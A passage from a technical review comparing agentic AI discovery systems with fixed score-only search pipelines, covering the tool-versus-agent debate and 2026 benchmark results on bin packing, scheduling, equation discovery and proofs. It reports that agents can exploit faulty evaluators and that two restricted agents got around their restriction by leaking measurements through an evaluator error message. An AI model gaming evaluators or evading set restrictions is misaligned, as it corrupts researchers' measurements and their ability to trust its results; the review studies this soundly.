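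Choice also helps when results are noisy. Researchers who check a clinical trial's data as they come in can often stop with a fraction of the patients a fixed trial would need. They can also assign more patients to the treatments with the most uncertain results. If the results of two treatments have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a trial with 50 patients on each estimates the difference between the treatments with a variance of 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20. With 25 patients on the first and 75 on the second, the variance falls to 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16. The researchers may not know which treatment varies more until they have seen some results.

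Gwern applies the same reasoning to the computation, training and design of AI systems. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to focus on and how long to calculate. A training program can choose which examples to use next, and a search program can choose the network's design. One of his examples is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which reached professional level by learning to predict human moves and became superhuman by playing against itself.

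These examples show the value of adapting to results, but a system can adapt without being a discovery agent. A few lines of code can halve a range without a model. FunSearch also adapts, by drawing on its better programs more often. Language models, including those inside score-only pipelines, now normally have the mechanism that lets a network concentrate on parts of its input. Much of Gwern's evidence therefore supports agents and pipelines equally. An agent's extra advantage has to come from decisions that the designers could not reduce to a rule before the run.

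Such decisions arise, for example, when the thermometer in the melting-point experiment drifts. The halving rule will still settle on a temperature, but it will be the wrong one. A scientist who noticed an odd result could repeat an earlier measurement or test the thermometer on a substance with a known melting point. The bin-packing agent did something comparable when it measured where its program wasted space instead of trying another variant. A designer can add a rule for each problem that has come up before, but can't write one for a problem that nobody expects.

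Karnofsky's tool could get many of these benefits by recommending each measurement for a person to carry out. That would be tolerable if each of the ten measurements took an hour of a person's time, but a search with a million steps would be too slow if a person had to carry out each one. In fast searches, then, the economic half of the argument reinforces the half about intelligence.

### The proof that an agent can imitate a tool

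Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. A tool's possible strategies all consist of communicating an answer. An agent with the same model can do that as well, and it has further strategies that involve other actions. If V is the expected value of the result, then

max V over the agent's strategies ≥ max V over the tool's strategies

because the best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best option in a smaller set it contains.

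The inequality is correct, but it compares the best available strategies, while a real system uses whatever strategy it has learned. Gwern partly accepts this, since he requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help and a long enough future for it to benefit from exploration. The proof does not account for a limited budget, a faulty score or damaging mistakes.

A limited budget matters because an agent spends money on deciding what to do. Suppose a pipeline costs $1 per candidate, while an agent costs $5 because it reads, plans and runs tests before it submits. Then $100 buys 100 candidates from the pipeline or 20 from the agent. If each of the pipeline's candidates has an independent 2% chance of success, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. To match that, each of the agent's candidates would need a 9.6% chance, almost five times as high. A good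 agent may reach that figure, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

A faulty score is a problem because a discovery system usually has access only to the evaluator's output. If V is that score rather than the result's true value, the proof guarantees only a higher score. A larger set of strategies can include more ways to exploit the evaluator, so an agent may score better than a pipeline and still deliver a worse result. Fixed searches also find exploits, but their models have fewer ways to look for them.

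The damage done by mistakes can reverse the ranking even when the score is right. Suppose a cycle with a human reviewer takes 2.4 hours and 90% of its results are correct, while a cycle without one takes half an hour and 40% of its results are correct. Counting only correct results, the process delivers 0.375 an hour with review and 0.8 without it. Now suppose each wrong result does damage equal to a fraction c of the value of a correct one. The value per hour is then (0.9 − 0.1c)/2.4 with review and (0.4 − 0.6c)/0.5 without it, so review produces more value per hour once c is above about 0.37.

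The case for letting a system explore freely is strongest where the system can affect little in the outside world. A bad program in a sandbox does almost no harm because the evaluator discards it, but a wrong choice of compound can use up weeks of laboratory time, and an agent with network access can do damage outside the project.

### Can tools stay tools?

Tools might also turn into agents because their users follow their advice. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a powerful tool, asked for the best plan to reach a goal, would often recommend that it be turned into an agent with that goal, because the AI would be one of the most effective resources its owner has. A commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create agents to pursue it. One reply was that a tool told to suggest a plan and then stop could still suggest one that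 turns it into an agent. Someone later pointed out that Google Maps, asked the way to one town, doesn't give directions to another.

This worry concerns systems that can plan around their own abilities. The pressure on current proposal tools is more ordinary. Another commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seems like a good idea at the time. A laboratory might let software order routine supplies, then repeat failed measurements, then choose the next sample, without deciding to build an agent.

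Karnofsky had considered that developers might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He thought the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. Gwern agrees that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Eric Drexler gave a different reply in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Gwern lists as an argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each doing a limited task such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some services can help develop others. Research could then speed up a great deal without any single agent pursuing long-term goals across all of it.

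This fits much of today's market, including AlphaEvolve, which Google sells to customers who bring their own evaluators. Specialised services are also easier to test and replace than one system that does everything. But a person or a model has to decide which service to use next and what to do with its output. If a person decides, the human step still limits the overall speedup, by Amdahl's law. If a model decides over many steps, the model and the services together make up a discovery agent. Drexler's reply is therefore a better argument against one all-purpose agent than against agents with limited tasks.

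*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. One part produces theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both parts keep track of their uncertainty. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

A system that gives reliable probabilities would help choose experiments without being an agent. A program could calculate how much each possible experiment is expected to reduce the uncertainty between rival theories, then recommend the one with the largest expected reduction. A person or a closed-loop laboratory could carry it out. In the laboratory example above, keeping the person's hour would slow the work only slightly, so a Scientist AI could compete well there. In the software example, the same arrangement would be several times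 slower than an agent.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. If this check added 0.1 hours to the software cycle, the cycle would take 0.6 hours and still run about 17 times as fast as at the start. Using the system this way would keep most of the speed, but it means accepting that people will build agents.

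A system that only explains and predicts may be hard to train. Gwern says the idea of agency arising inside a tool seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this by training their system to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Even if that works, the system may not be competitive.

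The history of language models so far partly fits both views. The models gained broad abilities before they could work alone for long, which is consistent with Karnofsky's view. Developers then connected the same models to tools and gave them longer tasks, as Gwern expected.

### What to expect if the argument is right

When a discovery system has an automatic score, neither an agent nor a pipeline waits for a person, so the economic half of the argument gives little reason to choose one over the other. Researchers can test the predictions of the intelligence half.

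If the argument is right, agents should beat fixed searches at equal budget. Both systems should use the same model and evaluator, and the budget should include the cost of the agent's reading, planning and private tests. An agent that wins only with five times the money may still be useful, but a fixed search with the same money might have done as well. The final comparison should also use problems new to both systems, in case one of them has tailored its answer to the evaluator.

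If Gwern's explanation is right, the gain should come mainly from the experiments that agents choose. But agents also write longer chains of reasoning than pipelines do and can read more of the earlier programs. To separate these causes, researchers can remove only the agent's ability to run its own tests, keeping the total budget the same. If the agent does just as well without the tests, Gwern's explanation is wrong for that problem, even if the agent still beats the pipeline.

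The gain should also grow as models get stronger. A weak model may choose uninformative experiments and misread the results, so giving it that freedom may do more harm than good. A stronger model should waste fewer experiments. But the gain could also shrink, because a very strong model might write an excellent candidate in a single reply and have little left to learn from experiments. To find out, researchers have to run both designs with several models and see whether the gap widens as the models get stronger, using problems hard enough that neither design is already close to the best possible score.

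## Agents against fixed search on problems with an automatic score

In 2026, three groups each built an agent and compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source score-only pipeline modelled on AlphaEvolve. Two of them also included other searches in the comparison. Peng and colleagues, who published in October, also ran their agent with its experiments switched off. Their test is the cleanest of the three because it isolates what the agent gains by experimenting.

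### One agent, with and without experiments

For the comparison, Peng and colleagues removed the tool that AgenticEvolve's agents use to run test scripts, along with the instructions about it, and changed nothing else. The restricted agents could no longer try anything out without submitting it, but they still kept one long conversation, chose which earlier programs to read and build on, and saw the score of every submission.

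OpenEvolve picks a parent program and a few others, and the model replies with one revision. All three set-ups had the same task description, starting program, evaluator and model. The agents could submit up to 90 programs per run, and OpenEvolve up to 180. Each set-up ran five times with each of three inexpensive models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash.

The two tasks were online bin packing and dynamic job-shop scheduling. In the scheduling task, jobs arrive at random at a workshop with ten machines, and each job needs between two and fourteen operations on them. Whenever a machine becomes free, the program decides which waiting operation starts next. Peng and colleagues measured how late the jobs finished on average and divided this by the figure for a published scheduling rule, so a result below 1 beats that rule.

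In the table, lower results are better, and the brackets give the average model cost of a run.

| Task and model | Agent with experiments | Agent without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 3.42% ($1.08) | 5.54% ($0.42) | 5.74% ($3.06) |
| Bin packing, GLM | 4.46% ($4.48) | 6.30% ($0.56) | 5.54% ($0.69) |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 3.70% ($3.69) | 5.98% ($0.34) | 6.13% ($1.10) |
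| Scheduling, DeepSeek | 0.840 ($0.60) | 0.970 ($0.10) | 0.911 ($1.84) |
| Scheduling, GLM | 0.847 ($1.47) | 0.928 ($0.14) | 0.931 ($0.48) |
| Scheduling, Qwen | 0.820 ($1.72) | 0.981 ($0.13) | 0.978 ($0.64) |

The agent with experiments had the best average in all six rows. To see whether luck could explain this, Peng and colleagues used a test based only on how the runs rank. If two systems are equally good, the chance that all five runs of one beat all five runs of the other is 2 in 252, or 0.8%. On bin packing with DeepSeek, all five runs of the agent with experiments beat all five runs of each rival. Nine of the twelve differences between this agent and a rival were significant at the 5% level. The exceptions were the restricted agent on scheduling with GLM, and OpenEvolve on scheduling with DeepSeek and on bin packing with GLM.

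The restricted agent and OpenEvolve did about equally well, with no significant difference in any row. Choosing which programs to read and build on therefore didn't lead to clearly better programs. But it saved money, since the restricted agent used half as many submissions and cost between a twentieth and four fifths as much as OpenEvolve. A moderate difference could easily go undetected in five runs, but the benefit of experimenting was large enough to detect with the same number.

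The improvement also carried over to new problems, so the agent had not just tailored its programs to the evaluator. On a standard set of 20 bin-packing problems that no system had seen, the full agent's programs averaged between 2.9% and 4.1% above the theoretical minimum, depending on the model. The other two systems averaged between 5.0% and 5.6%, and FunSearch's published rule got 5.3%.

Two of the restricted agents got information out of the evaluator anyway. One wrote a program that simulated about 150 packing rules while it loaded and returned their ranking in an error message. This makes the comparison slightly less reliable, but any effect would have favored the restricted version.

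### What a measurement adds to a score

The bin-packing submission traced earlier shows where the improvement can come from. On sequences the agent had not used for tuning, its table of scores reduced the excess from 6.59% to 6.19%, and the rule it then built from its measurements reduced it to 5.64%. The measurements and that rule therefore account for about 0.55 of the 0.95 percentage points gained. The agent also tested a smoother version of the rule itself and found it was worse, so it didn't need to use a submission to find out.

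The official score is one number for the whole program, but the agent's script estimated waste separately for each amount of free space. The way these estimates varied with free space suggested a different kind of rule.

The submission's official result of 5.392% was already better than OpenEvolve's average of 5.54% after 180 submissions with the same model. But averaged over the five GLM runs, the agent needed 17 evaluations to reach OpenEvolve's final result.

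A score can also point a search away from the right answer. Peng and colleagues found an example in their second set of tests, where each candidate is a formula with up to ten unknown constants. The evaluator fits the constants to data and returns the error. In one problem, a population P grows at the rate

dP/dt = P(a + bP + c sin ωt)

The formula is linear in a, b and c, so they are easy to fit once ω is known. The frequency ω is much harder to fit because it is inside the sine. From its default starting point, the evaluator's fitting routine converged to a wrong frequency, which gave the correct formula an error between 0.93 and 0.97. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1, so a search guided by the score alone would discard the correct formula.

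The agents that ran experiments tried many frequencies on the data, fitted the other constants at each one and refined the best. They then wrote the frequency, about 0.776, into the formula as a fixed number. AgenticEvolve runs three agents side by side, and two of them submitted the exact formula on their first attempt and the third on its second.

Without experiments, an agent ran the same search through the evaluator, testing one frequency per submission. It started at its 54th submission and got close enough at its 107th. Submissions can therefore replace experiments if the evaluator takes few resources to run and the agent has already identified what to look for. A pipeline called LLM-SR found the formula at its 209th sample. It had added a phase term to the sine, and with that extra constant the fitting routine happened to work.

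### Eleven equations against six

Peng and colleagues ran five systems on twelve such problems from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science. All except PySR used DeepSeek. They counted an equation as recovered if the system's chosen formula had the same structure as the true one, apart from negligible extra terms.

| System | How it works | Equations recovered | Evaluations | Model cost |
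|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | Agents that can analyse the data | 11 | 316 | $6.54 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | Agents that see only scores | 6 | 3,988 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | One agent that can analyse the data | 6 | 83 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | Score-only pipeline | 3 | 12,000 | $111.34 |
| PySR | Evolutionary search without a language model | 1 | – | None |

The full agent recovered every equation the restricted version did, plus five more. If the two were equally good, all five differences would favor the same system about one time in 16. This evidence is suggestive but weaker than the bin-packing result, because each system ran only once per problem.

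Without the script tool, the agents could neither see the training data nor run experiments, so the comparison also mixes the effects of the two. In bin packing, the test sequences were hidden from both versions, so it is the better test of experimenting alone.

Access to experiments doesn't explain the whole difference either, because an agent can waste its private tests just as a pipeline can waste candidates. SR-Scientist could analyse the data and cost almost the same as AgenticEvolve, but it recovered only six equations. On two of the problems it missed, it made nearly a thousand analysis calls each but evaluated only two different formulas.

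### Equal budgets and the price of repeated text

Much of the agent's cost advantage, $6.54 against $111, comes from how the provider charges for text. LLM-SR's model couldn't test its ideas, so it reasoned at length, writing about 15,000 tokens for each of 12,000 samples. At $0.60 per million tokens, that accounts for nearly all of the $111. AgenticEvolve wrote only 7.4 million tokens, but it sent 571 million tokens of input because it resent its growing conversation with every request.

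AgenticEvolve's cost advantage over LLM-SR, a factor of 17, comes mostly from DeepSeek's discount on cached input. DeepSeek keeps recently sent text in a cache and charges $0.003 per million tokens to read it again, a fiftieth of the normal input price. Nearly all of AgenticEvolve's input qualified for the discount. At the normal price, its runs would have cost about $90 and its advantage would have shrunk to a factor of about 1.2. The discount doesn't affect how many equations each system recovered, which was eleven for AgenticEvolve and three for LLM-SR.

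GLM's provider gives a smaller discount, charging a fifth of the normal price for cached text. GLM also wrote much shorter replies than DeepSeek inside OpenEvolve, which made OpenEvolve cheap to run. On bin packing with GLM, the agent and OpenEvolve were almost tied at equal cost. On average, the agent needed $0.96 to reach the quality that OpenEvolve reached for $0.69. In the other five combinations of task and model, the agent spent between $0.08 and $0.20 to match OpenEvolve runs that cost between $0.48 and $3.06.

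Repeated text made up about 87% of the agent's cost with GLM. At DeepSeek's cache price, the same runs would have cost roughly $1 instead of $4.48, and the agent would probably have won clearly instead of nearly tying. A laboratory that runs a model on its own computers has no price list, so it would have to work out the cost of repeated text itself.

The agent's better final result with GLM also took a larger budget. For $4.48, OpenEvolve could have tried about 1,200 revisions instead of 180, and nobody has tested how good its programs would then have been. The comparison with the restricted agent has the same problem, because experiments made a run between 2.6 and 13 times as expensive. On bin packing, the agent with experiments was better at equal cost with every model, and its lead widened as the budget grew. On scheduling, the restricted agent made early progress at low cost. With Qwen,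 the agent with experiments caught up after spending about as much as a complete restricted run, but with the other two models it had to spend more.

Other developers have also seen their agents get worse without testing tools. Peng and colleagues cite ReASearch, which lost a third of its accuracy on a set of abstract puzzles when it could no longer run code. Without them, the share of equation problems that SR-Scientist fitted fell from 63.6% to 35.7% with one model, and fell less with two others. The prediction that the gain comes mainly from experiments holds up well for bin packing. It holds for scheduling if the budget is large enough, and the equation results agree with it but can't establish it.

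### Two agents that run the whole search

AgenticEvolve still passes good programs between its agents according to fixed rules. *CORAL* (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more control over the search. They decide what to look up, when to run tests and what to submit, and they share a folder of earlier attempts, notes and reusable tools. The framework periodically prompts them to reflect, and it prompts them to change direction after five submissions without progress.

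The study, published in April, covered six mathematical problems and five from computer systems, such as ordering database transactions so that they finish sooner. It compared a single CORAL agent with OpenEvolve and two other systems, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX. All used Claude Opus 4.6, and the results are averages over four runs. EvoX rewrites its own rule for choosing programs when progress stalls, so it isn't strictly a fixed search, but its designers set limits on those changes.

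CORAL had the best average on nine problems and tied for the best on two. Its lead over the nearest rival ranged from about 0.1% on one mathematical problem to 15% on transaction scheduling. It typically needed 5 to 20 evaluations, while the others needed 60 to 100, but this count favours an agent because it leaves out the agent's private tests. Qu and colleagues set the budget in hours and iterations and didn't report model costs, so their study can't show which design does more with the same money.

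It is also unclear from their data whether private tests helped the agents. On the eleven problems, 37% of the attempts that an agent had tested privately improved on the best score so far, compared with 24% of all attempts. The tests may have caused the difference, or agents may have tested ideas that already looked promising. Removing the agent's memory, by stopping it from writing notes and reusable tools, made its results worse on all three problems that Qu and colleagues checked.

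Farahbakhsh and colleagues compare systems at equal cost, which CORAL does not. In their task, which Anthropic once gave to job applicants, each system rewrites a program that follows many inputs down a tree so that it runs in as few clock cycles as possible on a simulated processor. All the systems ran on Claude Opus 5 with little reasoning. The table gives the fewest cycles each had reached at a given model cost.

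| Model cost | AgentDiscover | CORAL | EvoX | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1,016 | 1,257 | 1,225 | 1,248 | 1,344 |
| $50 | 976 | 1,214 | 1,153 | 1,213 | 1,218 |
| $100 | 960 | 1,148 | 1,098 | 1,174 | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any rival did with $100, and it finished with 12.6% fewer cycles than EvoX. But CORAL, which is also an agent, was behind EvoX at every budget and slightly behind OpenEvolve at the two lower ones, so an agent can lose to a search with much less freedom. Farahbakhsh and colleagues credit AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to better management of the agent's context, the text it has to reread at each step. AgentDiscover regularly hands its database to a fresh agent, which keeps each step cheap.

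The other comparison at equal cost used five past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese site that holds programming competitions. In these contests, entrants write programs that look for good solutions to problems where finding the best one is impractical. Each system had between $120 and $200 per contest, and the official tests scored its program. The table gives the place each program would have taken among the original entrants.

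| Contest | AgentDiscover | CORAL | EvoX | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1st | 1st | 4th | 1st |
| AHC012 | 1st | 1st | 9th | 5th |
| AHC015 | 1st | 4th | 4th | 15th |
| AHC025 | 1st | 2nd | 21st | 37th |
| AHC041 | 1st | 1st | 31st | 10th |

Many people submitted improved programs after the contests ended. If those submissions count, AgentDiscover's places range from 1st to 5th, and OpenEvolve drops from 1st to 13th on AHC006.

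Each of these results comes from a single run, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues warn against making much of small margins. The pattern across the five contests is more convincing than any one result, because the two agents outscored both other systems every time. If the four systems were equally good, the probability of this would be 1/6 in a given contest and (1/6)⁵, or about 1 in 7,800, in all five. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, although better settings or prompts could still account for some of the difference.

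### How good the fixed searches are

An agent's lead over a pipeline means less if the pipeline is weak. In February 2026, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested how strong elaborate pipelines are by comparing them with two very simple methods. It did not test any agents.

One simple method uses a model to generate many programs independently and keeps the best. The other generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without errors, and then generates another batch. It doesn't favour high-scoring programs until it selects the best one at the end. ShinkaEvolve has dozens of settings that control which programs the model sees and how it revises them.

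On nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve study, each method had $20 per problem and used models from the same Gemini 2.5 family. The batch method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each of these problems, so the exact counts could change with more runs. On ten AtCoder problems, where each method could write only 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, the batch method matched or beat AIDE, a specialised system, six times, but independent sampling did so only twice.

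Gideoni and colleagues also found that the instructions can matter as much as the search. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square contains expert hints, such as trying larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them. A developer who writes a detailed prompt for a new agent and a short one for its rival could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for a benefit of agency. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem in their bin-packing and scheduling tests by giving every system the same task description.

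The way people set up the problem mattered even more in one case. On the uncertainty inequality problem, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods all lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20 budget, every method they ran reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large. The new version required a new evaluator, and neither a pipeline nor an agent with a locked evaluator can make that change.

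A later study, *Automated discovery has no universally superior harness* (Gupta and colleagues, July 2026), compared 30 fixed search strategies at equal budget. None was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and the full OpenEvolve recipe came last. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite this result as an argument for letting agents choose their own strategy. It is also a reason to discount some of the agents' wins, because OpenEvolve is the only system that all three agent studies compared their agents against.

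None of the three studies included plain repeated sampling on the same budget as a baseline, which would have been cheap to add. Gupta and colleagues also tried running several fixed strategies in parallel and giving more computing power to those with the best early scores. That would be an even stronger baseline, and nobody has yet tested the three agents against it.

OpenEvolve's weakness matters less for the main result of Peng and colleagues, because they compared an agent with a restricted copy of itself. Their bin-packing programs also beat FunSearch's published rule by a wide margin, although FunSearch had used a much older model. For the contests and the kernel exercise, the size of the agents' lead over the best possible pipeline is unknown.

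AlphaEvolve may be harder to beat than the open programs modelled on it, but Google hasn't released its code. Gideoni and colleagues list results for arranging spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions: 593 spheres for AlphaEvolve, 438 for the simple methods and 402 for ShinkaEvolve. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the difference doesn't measure the quality of its search. On another problem, the first autocorrelation inequality, AgentDiscover has beaten AlphaEvolve's published bound, with 1.50274 against 1.505, but it had web access and could have read about newer solutions.

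Each agent study also comes from the people who built the winning agent. CORAL finished first or tied for first on every problem in its developers' comparison, but lost to EvoX on the kernel exercise when another group ran CORAL with default settings. Developers know how to tune their own system and usually run rivals with default settings. Peng and colleagues took more care than most by adjusting OpenEvolve's settings to suit short runs and fixing all budgets beforehand.

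The first tests therefore mostly support the prediction that agents beat fixed searches at equal budget. The main exceptions are a near-tie on bin packing with GLM and CORAL's loss to EvoX. The tests covered only a few pipelines, at budgets of up to $200, and nobody outside the three groups has repeated them.

### Whether the gain grows with better models

There is no good evidence so far that stronger models gain more from being agents. Peng and colleagues used three small, cheap models, and experimenting helped each by a similar amount, between 1.8 and 2.3 percentage points on bin packing. Farahbakhsh and colleagues used stronger models but didn't vary the model on any one problem when they compared agents with other searches.

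Results from the kernel exercise, which two groups ran with different models, hint at the opposite. With Claude Opus 4.6, one CORAL agent's program took 1,350 cycles, about half of OpenEvolve's 2,740. With the stronger Opus 5, CORAL reached 1,148 cycles at $100, only 2% better than OpenEvolve's 1,174. The stronger model seems to have helped OpenEvolve much more than CORAL.

The two experiments differed in budget, settings and amount of reasoning, so this comparison is rough. Programs also get harder to improve as they get faster. But CORAL hadn't reached the limit, since AgentDiscover got down to 960 cycles with the same model. A better model may reduce a mediocre agent's advantage over fixed search, though a good agent may still find further improvements.

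In these studies, the choice of model often mattered more than the choice between an agent and a pipeline. Qu and colleagues also ran a single agent on the same eleven problems using MiniMax M2.5, an open model. On seven of them, it did worse than all three non-agent systems had done with Claude Opus 4.6. Four such agents working together did better than the single agent on all eleven problems, but they still did worse than those three systems on circle packing and on moving data cheaply between cloud providers.

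## Mathematics, algorithms and engineering, where a computer gives the score

Agents beat pipelines in most of the tests at equal cost, but the margins varied widely between problems. A score-only pipeline is most likely to match an agent when three conditions hold. The score must take little time and compute to calculate and must reflect the goal accurately, since the pipeline has little other information. The task must fit in one prompt, since the model can't look anything up before it replies. And the score must already show most of what could be learned between evaluations. Bin packing didn't meet this last condition, because the agent could measure where its program was wasting space.

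Designers can sometimes make up for an uninformative score by having the evaluator return more than a number. Peng and colleagues cite AHD Agent, whose two ready-made diagnostic tools brought its solutions one to two percentage points closer to the optimum. A pipeline could run such diagnostics after every evaluation and put the results in the next prompt, but someone has to know beforehand which diagnostics will be useful.

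### The price of an evaluation

It seems natural to choose a pipeline when evaluations are expensive, because an agent often costs more to run already. The bin-packing runs with GLM suggest the opposite. The model cost $4.48 in the agent's runs, which used 90 evaluations each, and $0.69 in OpenEvolve's, which used up to 180. Neither figure includes the computer time for the evaluations themselves. If each evaluation costs c dollars, the two runs cost the same when

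4.48 + 90c = 0.69 + 180c

which gives c = 3.79/90, or about 4.2 cents. Above that price the agent's run is the cheaper one, because it saves more on evaluations than it spends on the model. At an assumed $3 an hour for a graphics processor, 4.2 cents buys about 50 seconds. The same calculation gives between 1 and 3 cents for scheduling with GLM and for both tasks with Qwen. With DeepSeek, the agent's runs would have been cheaper even if evaluations were free.

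However, the agent also tests programs privately, and Peng and colleagues didn't price those tests. If the private tests before each submission cost t dollars, the agent's run is cheaper only when c − t is more than 4.2 cents. Bin packing probably doesn't meet this condition, because in the submission traced earlier, the agent ran most of its scripts on 200 or more sequences, while the evaluator used only 100. An agent saves money when it can use a rough test in place of a much more expensive official one, such as a short simulation instead of a long one.

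The agent's programs were also better by about 1.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.9, but the rank test gave p = 0.095, so the improvement is likely but not certain. Stopping the agent as soon as it matched OpenEvolve's final quality would lower the break-even price to about 0.2 cents.

Vesper, another system that Peng and colleagues cite, also did better with fewer, more carefully prepared candidates. With the number of tokens fixed, reasoning longer about each candidate improved results more than adding candidates did.

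Slow evaluations are a separate problem from expensive ones. If each takes an hour, 180 of them in a row take more than a week. Running them in parallel saves time. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve beat a published bound much sooner with 20 parallel threads than with 2, but needed more model calls in total.

### Mathematical constructions

Mathematicians often look for an object with an extreme property, such as the largest set that avoids some pattern. A computer can usually check such an object quickly and exactly, so these problems suit an automated pipeline well. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried, and found a better one on several.

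One success concerned Kakeya sets. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, three-dimensional space has only p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a full line in every direction, and the aim is to build one from as few points as possible. Georgiev and colleagues asked for a single program that would work for any prime and scored each candidate on many large ones. AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

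points for every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. Mathematicians already knew the first two terms, so the improvement is only in the small remainder.

The score could show only that the construction worked for the primes tested. Deep Think, another Google system, derived the formula and a proof. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer can check. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

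People also had to make the score informative. One problem is to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve produced better arrangements, and produced them faster, with a score based on distances than with a count of touching cylinders, which stays the same until two of them meet.

Sometimes AlphaEvolve lacked a single fact. Nikodym sets are closely related to Kakeya sets, and smaller ones are again better. In a plane of q² points, where q is a perfect square, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out roughly q log q points. Georgiev and colleagues then told it that leaving out about q^(3/2) was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a constant multiple of that number, and eventually matched the known result. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 94,000 points and q^(3/2) is about 1.03 million.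 The evaluator hadn't changed, so the gain came from the hint. An agent that could search the literature might have found this fact by itself.

A pipeline can be very cheap when the score is informative. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published bound on one inequality with a few dollars' worth of calls to a small model. The small model needed about twice as many calls as a stronger model that cost roughly 30 times as much per word of output. However, it could not find the most elaborate Nikodym sets.

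Much of what a pipeline does late in a run may not need a language model. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same program's ancestry. Most edits changed numerical settings, although new algorithms and efficiency improvements were more likely to raise the score.

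Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and tuned only the numbers in them. They used Bayesian optimisation, a classical method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. With 24 evaluations per program, tuning matched or beat the run's final result for 13 of 15 programs. In one case, 100 rounds of program search reached a score of 0.521, while a tuned mid-run program scored 0.886.

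This is a serious criticism of current pipelines, but it isn't a reason to prefer agents, because the tuner is itself a fixed search and needs fewer resources than either. A designer could add it to a pipeline in an afternoon.

Pipelines can therefore remain competitive at finding mathematical constructions, even though agents have narrowly beaten them on some of these problems. The deciding factor is a score that is exact, quick to compute and rises gradually. Georgiev and colleagues caution that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions within reach of known techniques, but is probably the wrong tool when a problem needs a deep new idea.

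### Proofs

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. The check takes little compute and is very reliable, but a pass-or-fail score gives a search little guidance, because a proof with one gap gets the same score as a hopeless one.

Suppose a theorem needs 20 lemmas (intermediate results) and a model proves each one half the time. If it writes the whole proof in one go, it will succeed about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). If it proves the lemmas one at a time and the proof checker Lean checks each, it needs about 40 attempts at lemmas in all. A fixed search can work this way if someone supplies the list of lemmas. In research, finding that list is often the hard part, and the list has to change when a lemma turns out to be false.

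Systems that keep track of partial work have an advantage. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google workbench in which agents search the literature, run calculations and attempt proofs under a mathematician's direction. It keeps a record of failed hypotheses, which a score-only pipeline would record only as low scores. Its 48% score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, was a record in May 2026. The workbench also helped researchers solve open problems.

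Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a newer benchmark that removes the person from the process. It contains 68 questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026, and a system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems with a budget of $300 per problem, and report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. If it used the full budget on every problem, each solution cost $10,200.

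Epoch AI gives each model one attempt and 72 hours per problem. The transcripts include code that the models ran, so these systems are agents with Lean as their evaluator. People and AI systems have solved 17 of the 68 problems since the launch, so the 3%, which measures a single attempt on a modest budget, shouldn't be read as an upper limit. The benchmark can't show whether a pipeline would have done worse for the same money.

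Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, which may differ from the question mathematicians had in mind. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean's natural numbers gives 0, and a convention like this can make a carelessly written conjecture easy to prove or refute. Epoch fixed its formal statements before the tests, so a model could not pick an easier version. When a developer publishes its own results, outsiders have to check the statements as well as the proofs.

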